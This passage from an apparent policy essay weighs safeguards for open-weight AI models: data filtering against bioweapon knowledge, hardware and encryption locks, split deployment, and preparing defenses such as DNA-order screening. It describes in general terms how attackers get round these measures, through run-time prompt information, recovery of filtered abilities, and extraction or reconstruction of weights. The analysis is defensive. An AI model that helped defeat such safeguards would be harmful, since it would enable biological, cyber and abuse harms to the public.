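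Suppression became more effective as the models grew, with about 3 times the resistance of filtering in the smallest model and 20 times in the largest. It made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. A developer that suppressed knowledge of dangerous viruses might therefore make its model less useful to vaccine researchers, who would need vetted access to another version.

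Filtering has a mixed record in specialised biology models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that attackers may still be able to recover harmful abilities from filtered biology models.

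Filtering also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, which is where a search tool's results would go. A model that lacks background knowledge may be worse at finding and judging such material, as a human novice is, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A host could filter the search results, but someone running a private copy could connect any search tool.

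Filtering training data adds little to the cost of training a new model, but it can't repair weights that are already public. Against determined misuse, it is the most promising proposal here that already works at a useful scale, though mainly for biological weapons and only if other developers of equally capable models filter too. It does much less for ordinary users. For example, a developer can't leave out material about suicide, because a model needs to know about the subject to respond sensibly to a person in crisis.

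### Hardware and cryptographic locks

A lock would let people download a model but run it only under certain conditions. With hardware locking, the model runs only on authorized secure processors. In principle, such a processor could also check that the serving software includes a required classifier, which would make a runtime safeguard compulsory even for people who host the model themselves.

A developer could also publish a model protected by homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and keep the only means of encrypting prompts for that model. Users would have to send each prompt to the developer, who could refuse to encrypt harmful ones. But users would lose the privacy that attracts many of them to open weights.

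Casper and colleagues report that current homomorphic encryption systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Casper and colleagues consider hardware locking useful for niche applications at best, partly because smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised equipment. Tse and colleagues mention encrypting the parameters and keeping the keys on the graphics processor, but nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model.

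In split deployment, a related idea, the developer keeps part of the model on its own server. The user's machine must then contact the server for every word or part of a word, which slows answers. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is with large models.

All these locks make the weights less open. They could also strengthen the few companies that make approved processors, which would undermine the argument that open models increase competition. And a lock has to hold against every attacker, because one attacker who extracts the complete weights can publish an unlocked copy.

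If locks worked at full scale, they could protect ordinary use well, provided people accepted locked models when unlocked ones were available. They would stop someone determined to misuse a model only if every model with the relevant ability were locked. Neither benefit is yet available for the models that matter most.

### Preparing for models without safeguards

Uren thinks it is impossible to keep dangerous models away from criminals and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a very capable hacking model on their desk. That would mean spending less effort on safeguards and export bans, and more on securing government and company networks.

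Özcan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to biology. Someone who gets a dangerous genetic sequence from an AI model may still need a company to make the DNA, so stricter screening of orders could stop the attack whichever model the person used. Such preparation is useful even against determined misuse, because switching to an uncensored copy doesn't get an attacker past the screening.

Open models can help extend safeguards to more deployments. Nvidia and other companies formed an alliance in July to build shared security tools. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia wants to combine openness with strong safeguards and rapid repairs. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access to new models so they can find and fix weaknesses before the weights are public.

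Preparation is expensive, however, and organisations that had no part in releasing the model pay much of the bill. It also does little when an attacker or user has no laboratory, supplier or secure network to get past. Better network security won't help a person in crisis who gets harmful advice from a companion app, or a student whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of them. Crisis services and fast removal of images can limit the damage, but only a safeguard on the model or app can prevent the output.

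Hadley objects that funders concentrate on speculative catastrophes and treat present harms as a matter of "societal resilience". Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. These figures support Hadley's point that work on safeguards shouldn't wait for a more capable model, though they don't show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI or how many cases involved open models.

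Uren and the supporters of staged release disagree mainly about whether a delay would help much. When large organisations fully fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, they typically take about six weeks, so delaying a powerful model's public release by four months would give many of them time to act. But they leave most such flaws at least partly unfixed, and extra time alone might change very little for those.
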